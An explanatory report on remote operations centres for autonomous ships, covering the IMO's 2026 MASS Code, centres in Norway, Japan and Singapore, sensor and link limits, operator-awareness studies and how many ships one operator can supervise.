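# Remote operations centres for autonomous ships: what operators see, what outsiders see, and who answers for harm

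## What a remote operations centre is and who stands outside it

A remote operations centre is a place away from a ship from which people can control some or all of its operations. It is usually a room ashore with screens for camera pictures, radar, charts and engine alarms, but it can also be in a vehicle or on another vessel. The ships carry computers that do part of a crew's work, and they sail with fewer people than usual or with nobody aboard. Companies now run such centres in Norway, Britain, Singapore, Japan and elsewhere.

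On an ordinary ship, the people in charge look out from a bridge that others nearby can see. A remote operations centre moves some or all of them to a building out of sight of the water and gives them data streams that nobody on the water receives. This raises the questions of how much the operators and the people on the water can know about each other, and who answers when somebody is harmed.

### The ship, the operator and the master

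The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, settled most of the vocabulary for autonomous ships in May 2026, when it adopted a safety code for them. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The preamble narrows this loose definition only a little. More automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS, and the technology must add to or replace something the crew would otherwise do, but an autopilot that holds a course arguably does that too. In practice the flag State, the country where the ship is registered, decides which ships the Code covers, because it applies where that country's maritime authority judges the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

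"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It describes a process or piece of equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine what to do without human intervention. The term applies to individual functions, so the same ship may have an autonomous collision-avoidance system and an ordinary engine room.

The Code's four "modes of operation" build on this by combining whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated with whether there are people on board. A ship can be in more than one mode at once, and it can change modes between the harbour and the open sea. The concept of operations is the document that describes the ship, its limits and the role of people in running it. In it, the company must set out which functions work in which mode, which person or software supervises them, and whether that person is aboard or ashore. Older writing uses a scale of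 four degrees, from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one. The IMO used that scale in a review of its treaties that ended in 2021. The scale grades whole ships, so it does not describe well a vessel whose engineer is ashore and whose navigator is on the bridge.

A remote operator is a qualified person whom a company employs or engages to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a centre. Under the MASS Code, the operator should have qualifications at least as high as those in the international training convention for seafarers (STCW), plus training in remote work.

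Whatever its mode of operation, every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may hold the responsibility at any moment. The master may sit in the centre, but if anyone is on board, even a single mechanic, the master should be on board too.

### Centres at work in 2025 and 2026

The company Massterly runs the best-documented centre, in Horten on Norway's Oslofjord. In 2024 Kongsberg, the technology group behind much of the equipment, listed the centre's ships as the container vessel *Yara Birkeland*, which shuttles between a factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik, and the cargo ships *Marit* and *Therese*, which cross the fjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. The *Yara Birkeland* began with a crew of five. According to another Kongsberg account, it had three by 2024 and planned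 to have two once the technician moved ashore.

That move has since happened in small steps. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval to supervise one ship from shore in July 2025, approval for two ships per operator in October, and a trial with three from February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, one technician, Kenneth Vestly, worked from Horten with the bridge teams, who stayed aboard. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that by June 2026 a single chief engineer ashore was overseeing three ships. *Marit*, built to cross the fjord with nobody on board, still carried two people while awaiting final approval. The navigator is supposed to come ashore next and the captain last, which fits the Code's rule about masters, under which a captain can leave only when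 everyone else has left.

Norway also has vessels that actually sail with no crew on board. One is *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed. In May 2026 it and a sister vessel were working in the North Sea and in Australian waters, according to Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* ("Reach had to prove that it had control without people on board"). An executive of the operator told Fenstad that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

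Japan's programme, MEGURI2040, is larger and covers more kinds of ship. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds it, lists four vessels that passed government inspection as autonomous ships between December 2025 and March 2026: the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage*, and the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, which carries wheeled cargo. The largest is *Genbu*, which is about 134 metres long, carries 700 standard containers, and works the coast between Kobe and Tokyo, according to Weathernews. Two centres support the four ships. The Nippon Foundation opened a fixed one in July 2024 at the headquarters of the electronics maker Furuno in Nishinomiya, and completed a mobile one in February 2025. In December 2025 the mobile centre was at a port in Okayama during a demonstration by the ferry. Its work there included analysing the weather and monitoring the ship's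 equipment for faults, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026).

The project's ships are certified to sail with a crew, although the project's name includes the words "fully autonomous" and Weathernews' *MEGURI2040 Second Stage Results Announced* (2026) compares the ships to "Level 4" self-driving cars. They are designed so that software makes decisions while people monitor and intervene. The shipping company NYK (2026) explains that after the first of two inspections, people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the second, the ship may sail autonomously "with onboard crew only", so the owner can leave the system's developers ashore.

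Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company with a control centre in Southampton, originally planned to control its ships from shore, but the fleet it built has small crews. ASIS International described the original scheme, in which 20 operators in Southampton would control every move of 17 robotic ships. Ocean Infinity still called the ships "uncrewed" when it announced the centre's first robotic work beyond line of sight. When the company received its last 86-metre survey ship, twelve of the new vessels were in operation and two more were to follow, according to Offshore Energy's *Ocean Infinity takes delivery of final survey vessel*. The shore centre monitors the vessels live and controls their robotic equipment, so people on land now operate the underwater robots and sensors more than the ships.

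Ocean Infinity does run some vessels without crews. Haagensen's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which a small team ashore oversees several uncrewed vessels at once. Haagensen is an executive at the company and has a business to promote, but he acknowledges that operating without a crew is more demanding because nobody can walk over and fix a fault. In August 2026, Singapore's port authority and the company announced a trial of autonomous and remote operations in port waters (CNA, *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations*, 2026).

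Singapore already has another centre. OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, opened one in September 2026 for its long-range uncrewed survey vessels. According to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), the pilots there are certified master mariners who keep a continuous watch, and the centre has passed an inspection against the recommended practice of a marine contractors' association. When OMS announced the opening, it did not say how many vessels or pilots were involved.

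Few commercial ships are run from shore. IMO (2026) describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with more on trial, but gives no figure. Of the vessels named here, seven carry cargo or passengers, and all seven have people aboard. The ones that sail with nobody aboard do survey and surveillance work. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the ship classification society ABS, sees the industry's attention shifting from unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. For the next few years, then, the typical case is a ship with a small crew and some colleagues in an office. This is in some ways harder for outsiders to understand than a ship with nobody aboard, because they can see someone on the bridge without knowing who is doing what.

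### Which ships the Code covers, and when it will bind

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. It is not mandatory for governments, so the text uses "should" where a binding rule would use "shall".

The MASS Code formally covers only cargo ships to which the first chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, applies. "Cargo ship" there includes nearly anything that is not a passenger ship, even survey vessels, but the chapter generally concerns ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. The *Olympia Dream Seto* is a passenger ferry. *Genbu*, *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* all trade within one country. A 24-metre survey boat almost certainly falls below the tonnage limit. Most of the ships that gave the industry the experience behind the Code therefore fall outside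 it, unless their governments choose to apply it anyway. The resolution that adopted the Code invites governments to extend it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service altogether.

A binding version is meant to follow. Governments and companies would first report how the voluntary Code works, in an "experience-building phase". The binding version would then be drafted in 2028, adopted by 1 July 2030 and brought into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The working group agreed that 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as the target for adoption and left room to revisit it.

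There is some reason to agree with the doubters. The working group ran out of time in May before it could discuss how the experience-building phase should run, so the evidence for the binding rules has no agreed format yet. One delegation objected that nobody has enough experience of remote centres to decide whether a centre can count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The adopted text leaves that choice to each flag State. Others pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical staff to oversee autonomous ships.

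The committee was due to consider the reporting framework at its next session, as well as a template for reports and a specification for the database that will hold them. The session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of 5 December, the session had not begun.

### Operators, third parties and everyone else on the water

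The people whom such a ship affects fall into three groups.

Some of them operate it: the master, the remote operators, any crew on board, and the company that employs them. They have the data.

The MASS Code uses the term "third parties" for people or bodies that have no part in the ship's operation but are "engaging with it". The examples include vessel traffic services (the shore stations that monitor and advise ships in a port or waterway), ports, pilots, maintenance workers and persons in distress. Most of them have a way to contact the ship or its centre, and a professional reason to do so.

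Other people are near the ship without engaging with it, such as a fishing crew working its gear, a kayaker crossing a fairway or a family living beside a narrow channel. The Code's list of examples ends in "etc.", so it could be read to include them, but the word "engaging" suggests otherwise. A kayaker whom the ship passes at thirty metres is probably not a third party, but becomes one if the kayak capsizes. "Outside stakeholder" is a more useful term for anyone the ship can affect who has no part in operating it, including both the pilot and the kayaker.

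The distinction matters because the Code protects both groups but does not treat them alike on information. One of its objectives is that all ships should coexist safely, and when a MASS gets into trouble its planned response should avoid harm to human life and to other ships. However, the chapter on risk assessment lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the ship itself, and omits people in other boats. The general principles in the Code's first two parts provide for operators to receive accurate and timely information, for relevant third parties to be able to judge how urgent an alert is, and for authorities to obtain recorded data on request. They contain no comparable provision for the kayaker or the family on the shore.

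### Awareness and accountability

The three levels of situational awareness help specify what a person on the water needs to know. The first is perceiving what is around, such as a ship, its position and the fact that it is slowing down. The second is understanding what that means, and the third is projecting what will happen next. The MASS Code includes all three in its definition of situational awareness and applies them to the ship's navigation system as well as to people. Each level depends on the one before, and a person can perceive a ship clearly but be unable to understand what it is doing or predict what it will do next.

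Accountability is a relation in which an actor has a duty to explain its conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it in roughly these terms in 2007. For a remotely supervised ship, the actor may be the master, the company or the software's developer, and the body may be the flag State's maritime authority, an accident investigator or a court. A rule on accountability may identify only one of the two parties. The Code's passage on software, for instance, requires that programs be auditable and traceable to the firms that make or run them, which identifies the actor but not the body to which the firm must answer.

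Suppose a small cargo ship is crossing a fjord under supervision from shore when a sensor fails. The ship can no longer stay within its operational envelope, the set of conditions in which it may operate, so it enters a fallback state, a response chosen in advance, which in this case is to stop and hold position. The remote operator gets an alert, as the Code requires, but a fisherman two hundred metres away gets none. He can see that the ship has stopped, but he can't tell whether it is giving way to him, has broken down or is waiting for a berth. He guesses that it will stay put and crosses ahead of it. The sensor recovers, the ship moves off, and he cuts his gear loose to get clear.

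He would like an explanation. To complain usefully, he needs to know that the ship was in a fallback state, that somebody ashore was supervising it, and which company and country to write to. Without that, he can only report that a ship stopped and started again, which is not an offence. The flag State's authority could demand the ship's records, but it has no particular reason to. The operator is not in a much better position. If the cameras did not show the fishing gear in the water, she let the ship move off without understanding what lay ahead of it, and if an investigator asks her why, she can truthfully say only that she did not know the gear was there.

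## Building a picture of the sea from shore

The operator could have missed the fishing gear in the fjord for several reasons. Perhaps no camera pointed at it, or the ship's software mistook the marker buoy for a wave. Video compression may have smoothed the buoy away, or it may have appeared on one screen while she was looking at another. Unlike an officer on a bridge, an operator ashore can't look out of a window, so she depends on the ship's instruments and every system between them and her desk.

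### Sensors, and the software that sorts their output

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) write in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that autonomous ships need a wider and more redundant set of sensors than ordinary ones. Their list includes day and night cameras, sound detectors, weather instruments and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Ships also have radar and the automatic identification system (AIS), which vessels use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, but every one of these sources has its own gaps.

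| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight cameras | Colour, shape, the lights and signals that other vessels show | Most things at night or in fog; anything behind spray or glare |
| Thermal cameras | People, engines and warm hulls in the dark | Colour; distant objects in fog or heavy rain |
| Radar | Distance and bearing in darkness and fog | Low wooden or plastic objects, especially among waves |
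| Lidar | Exact shapes and distances close in, for example at a berth | Distant objects; spray and fog scatter the laser |
| AIS | Name, course and speed of vessels that transmit | Everyone who does not transmit |
| Microphones | Horns and shouts, and roughly where they come from | Faint sounds under wind and engine noise |
| Machinery sensors | Temperatures, pressures, vibration | Any part on which nobody fitted a sensor |

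Small objects are hard to pick out on camera even on a clear day. Suppose a camera covers 90 degrees with an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 200 metres, the fisherman's distance in the fjord, each pixel spans about 16 centimetres, so a 30-centimetre marker buoy is about two pixels wide. At 500 metres it is less than one pixel wide. A person with good eyesight resolves detail roughly three times as fine and can use binoculars. An operator can zoom in, but then loses sight of what is on either side.

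A computer on board then matches the streams, a process called sensor fusion. If a radar echo, a shape on camera and an AIS message show the same position, the software joins them into one track with a name, a distance and a course. This spares the operator from comparing three displays, but it hides how certain the match is. To filter out echoes from waves, tracking software commonly ignores an echo until it has appeared in several radar sweeps. Two objects close together, such as a boat and the gear behind it, may become a single track.

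The software also has to identify each object. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study with sea trials in a Norwegian harbour, tested how well general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could do this from a single camera image. The test used 40 harbour scenes, ten each of a fire, a sign with instructions, a person in the water and a diver's flag. Another AI model graded the answers against short human-written descriptions, giving half the marks for recognising the hazard and a quarter each for explaining why it mattered and suggesting a sensible action. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 but took about a minute per image, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

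The average scores obscure large differences between hazards. Of the answers about diver's flags, 64% scored in the bottom quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water and 1% for fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for an ordinary buoy. Some of these wrong answers still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which is reasonable advice almost anywhere, so an operator could easily believe the software had understood the scene. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test covered only one harbour and excluded night, rain and glare. Some of the fires and signs were AI edits, which may have been easier to spot than real ones.

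The same project tried a filter that flags unfamiliar scenes. The software describes each image in one sentence, converts the sentence into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for 1,000 ordinary images. If none is similar enough, it raises an alert. It caught all ten artificial anomalies and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The filter handles an image every one or two seconds, so a 4% error rate would mean roughly 70 to 145 false alarms an hour if it treated each image separately. A stricter threshold would cut that number but could miss more real hazards.

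### Getting the picture ashore

One high-definition camera running at 25 frames a second produces about 1.2 billion bits of uncompressed video a second, while a practical link might carry a few million. Compression software makes the video fit by sending a complete picture now and then and only the changes in between, and by discarding fine detail that viewers seldom notice. This loss hardly matters in a film, but at sea the discarded detail may include a buoy two pixels wide on choppy water.

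The compressed data then travels by direct radio, the mobile network or satellite. After an early remote-control test, the marine technology company Wärtsilä concluded that the satellite links of the time could not give an operator the same awareness as an officer on the bridge. It suggested that ships could use 4G near the coast, where they meet most of the traffic, according to GTMaritime's *Remote operation on ships*. Satellite links have improved since, but a ship that moves between networks still uses one link in harbour and another offshore.

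Every link adds delay. At 12 knots a ship moves about 6.2 metres a second, so if the picture takes two seconds to arrive, the ship is about 12 metres ahead of where the screen shows it. If another vessel is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them is about 25 metres smaller than it looks. If the operator then takes one second to react and the command takes half a second to arrive, the ship has moved nearly 22 metres from its position in the picture by the time it receives the order. This matters a great deal alongside a quay or with a kayak ahead, but hardly at all in open water, because a large ship takes far longer than that to turn.

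Some of this delay is unavoidable. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to get there and back down, and sending a picture to shore and a command back to the ship takes almost half a second. With satellites a few hundred kilometres up, these delays fall to a few thousandths of a second. Cameras, compression, network queues and screens add more delay, by amounts that vary between installations. The reported delay in the Norwegian harbour trial, which ran over 5G, was about 30 seconds, but this was mostly the time the AI model took to answer, so it is a poor measure of the link's delay. A centre can measure its own total delay by pointing the ship's camera at an accurate clock and comparing the time shown on the screen with the actual time.

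The items on the screen also differ in age. A radar antenna that turns 24 times a minute refreshes each echo every two and a half seconds. A large ship on a steady course at 12 knots sends its AIS position every ten seconds, so if the link to shore adds a two-second delay, the last reported position can be 12 seconds old and wrong by 74 metres. Software usually corrects for this by moving the symbol forward along the ship's last known course, which works only until the ship turns.

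The IMO's MASS Code has a short chapter on connectivity, which sets no numerical limits. It says the link should be "adequate to ensure the safe operation of MASS", taking into account bandwidth (how much data it carries per second), latency (the delay), reliability, resilience and whether data arrives intact. The company should set requirements for each phase of the voyage and each mode of operation, allow for weather, and monitor the link against those requirements. If the link falls short, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Numerical limits are therefore still needed, but they go in the company's documents for the flag State rather than in a public standard.

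There is a decent case for the Code not setting a fixed limit on delay. An engineer watching oil temperatures can tolerate a ten-second delay that would make berthing impossible, and any fixed limit would soon look dated. But without one, two flag States could approve very different delays for the same manoeuvre in the same harbour, and both would be following the Code.

The provision on failures is stricter. Connectivity should remain "at capacity" after any single failure. A slow backup that carries only alarms would not satisfy this if the operator needs video to control the ship. Two satellite terminals that share a power supply would not satisfy it either, since one fault would stop both. Under the Code, data should also be ranked in an order agreed in advance and written into the concept of operations, so that the most important data still gets through when capacity drops. Given the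 rule on single failures, the ranking should matter mainly in bad weather, on crowded networks or after a second fault.

A company might give the stop command first priority on the link, followed by alarms and the ship's own position, the list of tracked objects, one forward camera, and finally the remaining cameras. This order is sensible because an AIS position report takes up 168 bits, while video takes up millions of bits per second. But when the link is poor, the operator depends most on the software's classification and has the least video to check it. If the software has missed a fishing buoy, she loses her only other chance of noticing it.

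The operator also needs to know when the picture has got worse, because a frozen picture of calm water looks the same as a live one. At 12 knots, a ship moves 185 metres during a 30-second freeze. Under the Code, operators should be able to see the state of the connection at their control station.

For short interruptions, the designer Thomas Porathe, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), proposes running a copy of the ship's AI system in the control centre. The copy would receive the same updates, and during a glitch it would go on showing what the ship was probably doing. This could work well for the ship's own movements, which follow from its plan. It could not show a boat that came round a headland after the data stopped. (Longer losses of the link call for a fallback response by the ship itself.)

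### The console and "ship sense"

The chain ends at the operator's screens. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) presents a typical arrangement, designed for a ferry project in Gothenburg. The left-hand screen shows the whole fleet and which vessel needs attention. Operators use the right-hand screen to examine and respond to a single event, and smaller screens show each vessel without allowing control. Two people from the ferry project reviewed the prototype and found its logic understandable. Their review was a useful check on the design, but it did not test whether operators notice what the screens show.

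Screens cannot show everything that people on board notice. An officer feels the deck tilt in a turn and the hull slow as the water gets shallow. An engineer hears trouble in a bearing before its temperature rises, or smells hot oil. Mariners call this feel for a vessel "ship sense". In *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson found that losing these bodily cues affects engineering as well as navigation. This matters for Norway's cargo ships, where the engineer is the first to move ashore. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe adds that ship sense can fade, because operators of reliable ships will seldom need to intervene.

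The collision regulations require a look-out "by sight and hearing", and a ship under way in fog sounds its horn at least every two minutes. Under the MASS Code, autonomous ships are expected to follow those regulations, so a centre that handles the look-out needs a way to receive sound from the ship. Many large ships have fully enclosed bridges, and their officers already listen to the outside through microphones and loudspeakers.

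The most ambitious attempt to bring ship sense ashore is Prometheus, a workstation that NTNU developed through seven rounds of design. It began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound, and controls that give feedback by touch. The team used operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements, and tried the workstation on *milliAmpere1*, a small experimental ferry. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that these features "substantially improved" operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. The article, from a Norwegian industry network, gives no scores or number of participants, so readers can't tell how large the gain was or which feature produced it. Touch and directional sound probably help with steering and with locating a horn, but the workstation's description mentions no substitute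 for smell.

### Tests of what remote operators notice

*Foundation models on the bridge* describes a later trial of Prometheus, in which five people took turns supervising *milliAmpere1*, a five-metre ferry, in a sheltered harbour basin in Norway. The ferry carries ordinary and infrared cameras, radar and lidar. The participants were told to imagine that they were responsible for several ferries. They were not told beforehand about the hazard, a diver's flag on a blue buoy, which is similar to the fisherman's marker. After a researcher triggered the alert by hand and the AI model chose an evasive path, the participant came to the station, worked out what was happening and steered the ferry to a dock. The participants thought aloud throughout and answered questions afterwards.

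All five recognised the hazard "to some extent" and docked safely, but they had trouble with the layout. The upper screen showed the camera view, the alert and the AI's explanation, and the lower one showed a map with the hazard's position, the time since detection and the ferry's predicted path. Those watching the camera view missed information on the map, and vice versa. Several could not tell when the system had first detected the hazard. They found the AI's text too long to read in the moment, and asked for the hazard and the ferry's course to be drawn directly on the camera image.

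This is good evidence about the display, since people overlooked information that was there, but weak evidence about professional operators. The participants came from inside the project's own organisation, three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. All five said the alert system was better than no guidance, but the trial didn't test the same hazard without guidance, so this was only their opinion.

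Adnan, Wang and Perera (2024) simulated harder traffic in *Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels*. Their case study, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, showed that operators "may not make optimal decisions" in complex waters because their situational awareness is limited, and they concluded that centres should give operators more support in maintaining it. In 2015, Man, Lundh and colleagues had already described adequate situational awareness as a primary challenge in work on unmanned merchant ships, in *From desk to field*. The simulation shows that limited awareness can lead to poor decisions, but not how often it would do so on a working ship with its own sensors and route.

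Neither of these studies deals with a picture that is clear and complete but wrong. The MASS Code calls for checks that data comes from an authorised source and reaches the centre intact. Those checks protect the data on its way ashore, but if somebody feeds false satellite signals to the ship's receiver, the link will accurately transmit a false position.

Researchers tested this with simulator exercises in a study published in 2024. The participants were 75 final-year navigation cadets from a British university and, in a second workshop, serving navigators, including a marine pilot. They filled in a questionnaire and discussed remote operation for 50 minutes. In teams of five or six, they also took a simulated 393-metre container ship through two short exercises. In the first, the ship was passing Land's End in fog when its satellite position began to drift east by 300 metres every two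 minutes.

The cadets and the less experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice that the position was false, by which time it was 1.2 kilometres out. The senior navigators noticed almost at once and needed about 15 seconds to check and report it. They compared the position with radar bearings to the coast, which anyone in the room could have done. In the questionnaire, 82.5% of the cadets had said that they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, but in the simulator most of them kept following the false position. The senior navigators admitted that they too could have missed a slower drift, or one where the attacker had also altered the radar picture to match.

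In the second exercise, the rudder jammed hard over and the engine ran at full power as the ship approached Valencia. Everyone noticed within seconds, but the teams hesitated for about 40 seconds on average before starting an emergency response. The researchers had designed the grounding to be unavoidable, so the exercise measured only how people reacted.

The lesson for remote centres is that operators need independent sources to compare, such as radar laid over the chart, and the habit of comparing them. But the exercises took place on a simulated bridge with a whole team. An operator working alone might be slower, or might be quicker if software compared the sources and alerted her.

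The runs in both the harbour trial and the simulator exercises were also short, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. A real watch consists mostly of hours in which nothing happens, and these tests can't show whether someone would still spot a small buoy in the fifth hour. Neither test compared how the same people saw the same scene from a bridge and then from a console. The tests therefore show ways in which a remote picture fails, but not whether it fails more often than the view from a bridge.

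### Where a centre may see more

The view from a bridge also has serious gaps. On a loaded container ship, the cargo hides the water just ahead. International bridge design rules allow a blind area in front of the bow of up to two ship lengths or 500 metres, whichever is less. For a ship as long as *Genbu*, the limit is about 268 metres, enough to hide a kayak that a bow camera would show. Cameras at the stern and along the sides cover areas that an officer on a crewed ship could check only by walking across the bridge or sending somebody aft. At night, a thermal camera can pick out a swimmer's head that even the best look-out would miss.

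A centre can also use information gathered away from the ship. Zhang and colleagues describe small drones that scan ahead of a vessel. They also describe a European project's proposal to connect sensors on shore to the ships' network. A radar on a headland could show traffic round the bend before the ship's sensors or anyone on its bridge could detect it.

Most of this equipment would work just as well on a crewed ship. An officer with a bow camera and a thermal display has everything the remote operator has, and can also look out of the window and feel the ship move. The argument for the centre is therefore about money and attention. A company that saves on crew quarters and wages may buy better sensors, and an operator at a centre can ask a second person to look at a doubtful picture, which the only officer on a small ship's bridge at night cannot do.

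Recordings are probably the centre's clearest advantage over a look-out's memory. In the fjord, the ship's cameras might have filmed the fisherman setting his gear ten minutes before the sensor failed. With a replay function, the operator could have replayed that moment and marked the place on her chart before letting the ship move off. But she would have needed a reason to look for the recording, and it would have had to be ashore already or come over the same link as the live video.

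## Supervising several ships and taking over control

A remote operator may have several ships to watch, and a clear picture of the sea is useful only while she is looking at it. For most of her watch, the software steers and she supervises. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and describe the work as a loop of monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control. They found that unsafe human actions cluster in emergencies and during handovers of control.

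### A watch from handover to handback

A watch begins with a handover. The outgoing operator explains where each ship is, what traffic is near it, which equipment has faults and which alarms she has silenced. Under IMO's MASS Code, the incoming operator should have enough time to build situational awareness, and should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre, before taking responsibility. The same applies to a master who takes command from a centre.

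The Code sets no minimum time for a handover. If a proper handover takes five minutes per ship, six ships take half an hour, and somebody has to keep watching all six during that time. Overlapping shifts would solve this. Handing the ships over one at a time also makes sense, because one of the six could be manoeuvring to avoid a hazard at any moment. The watchkeeping rules for ordinary ships require officers to postpone a handover during such a manoeuvre.

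The operator then monitors each ship, checking it against its voyage plan and watching the surrounding traffic, the engines and the link. Any crew on board can share the watch with her, provided everyone knows who has authority over what. The Norwegian cargo ships already divide the work this way, with an engineer ashore and navigators on the bridge.

When something goes wrong, the software raises an alert. A centre can produce too many alerts, so the MASS Code has a chapter on managing them. Where practicable, one situation should cause only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. A console that shows alerts from several ships should group them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Other people may see an alert, but only the person in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence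 it. The master should receive alerts at all times. The Code's examples of triggers include entering a fallback state, losing backup equipment and a power failure in the centre.

An operator can acknowledge every alarm and still miss the problem. Porathe gives the example of the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, based on the investigation's interim findings. Between 5 and 9 a.m. on 23 March 2019, its four diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged them, and each one cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators shut down automatically and the ship lost all propulsion with 1,373 people on board. The ship was about its own length from running aground when the engineers restarted the generators.

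Porathe criticises the automation for shutting down the engines to protect them without letting anyone judge whether the ship was in a good place to stop. That morning's alarms are just as relevant to a remote centre. Each looked harmless on its own, and the ship kept going towards the storm. A rule of one alert per situation would have helped only if the software had grouped the 18 brief alarms on four generators as a single situation.

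After an alert, the operator has to work out what is happening on a ship she may not have looked at for an hour. Under the Code, she should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do this before she takes control. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe proposed a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display". It would open automatically when the ship sent an alert, and show the situation, the software's interpretation of it and the software's planned action. A timer would count down to that action, and the operator could let it go ahead, click on an alternative or take the controls.

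Porathe had not tried the display with users when he published the idea, and he acknowledged its main weakness. If the software misdiagnoses the problem, the screen fills with irrelevant information and the operator loses time. The screen never opens if the software fails to detect a problem.

The countdown follows from his view that the software must always have a plan and never give up. His cautionary example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the automation handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot, and the crew could not make sense of their displays. If a ship's software always has a plan, it stays in charge when the operator is slow or absent, which is usually better than having nobody in charge. But an operator who has not understood the situation then approves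 the plan by default.

If the operator decides to step in, the override should take effect immediately. Under the MASS Code, it should be simple to use and independent of the system it overrides, so that a crashed navigation program cannot block it. Only one location should have control at any time, and displays in the centre and on board should show which one. Otherwise, an officer on the bridge might turn to starboard while the operator ashore, seeing the same danger, orders a turn to port.

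An immediate override does not help an operator who is unsure what to do with it. Porathe doubts that operators who are long out of practice could steer a ship entirely by hand from shore. He suggests that they set the ship's heading and speed, or drag its waypoints on a chart, and keep a joystick for emergencies.

The last step is to give control back to the software. The company should define in advance how a ship recovers from a fallback state, and the ship should avoid harming other vessels while it recovers. In the fjord example, the operator made her mistake at this step. The sensor had recovered, so her screens presumably showed a ship fit to continue, but a working sensor is no evidence that the water ahead is clear. A sensible procedure would require a fresh look around before the ship moves, as when leaving a quay.

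### How many ships one person can supervise

The early and much-repeated figure of six ships per operator comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ended in 2015. Porathe, who took part, recalls that the project wanted each operator to monitor up to six ships "during relaxed conditions". It expected each operator to monitor fewer in complicated waters, and probably only one during mooring. Six was therefore a planning figure for quiet ocean passages, and nobody had shown that an operator could handle six ships in trouble.

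Porathe has since suggested varying the number of ships per operator during a shift, so that each operator alternates between open ocean and busy port approaches. He would also give each operator a "readiness level", which is the time she may need to respond. This might be seconds for an operator with one ship in a narrow channel and minutes for one with several ships at sea. The ship's software would use the level to alert her early enough to respond.

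The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships for a centre. Each ship has its own safe manning document, which lists the people needed to run it, and a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for its watches. Every flag State that issued one of those manning documents must approve the plan. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. The master must be on board whenever anyone else is, so one person cannot be master of two crewed ships at once. The Code does not settle whether one person may be master of several ships with nobody aboard.

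The number of ships matters because more than one can need the operator at the same time. Suppose that each of six ships needs ten minutes of attention once every five hours, at a random time. Together they take up 12 minutes of every hour, so the operator is free for 80% of her watch. But while she spends ten minutes on one ship, each of the other five has a 1 in 30 chance of needing her. The chance that none of them does is (29/30)⁵, or about 84%, so the chance that at least one does is about 16%.

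| Ships | Share of the operator's time | Chance that another ship calls while she handles one | Clashes to expect in eight-hour watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | None | None |
| 2 | 7% | 3% | About one in nine watches |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | About one in three watches |
| 6 | 20% | 16% | About three in two watches |

Going from three ships to six doubles the work but makes clashes nearly five times as common. A manager who looked only at average workload would think an operator with six ships had plenty of spare time.

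The calculation assumes that the ships get into difficulty independently, which is optimistic. Ships on the same route meet the same storm, a network fault can cut off all of them together, and sister ships that run the same software share its bugs. If six ships need help at once and each takes ten minutes, the last one waits 50 minutes. In a storm, each would probably take longer.

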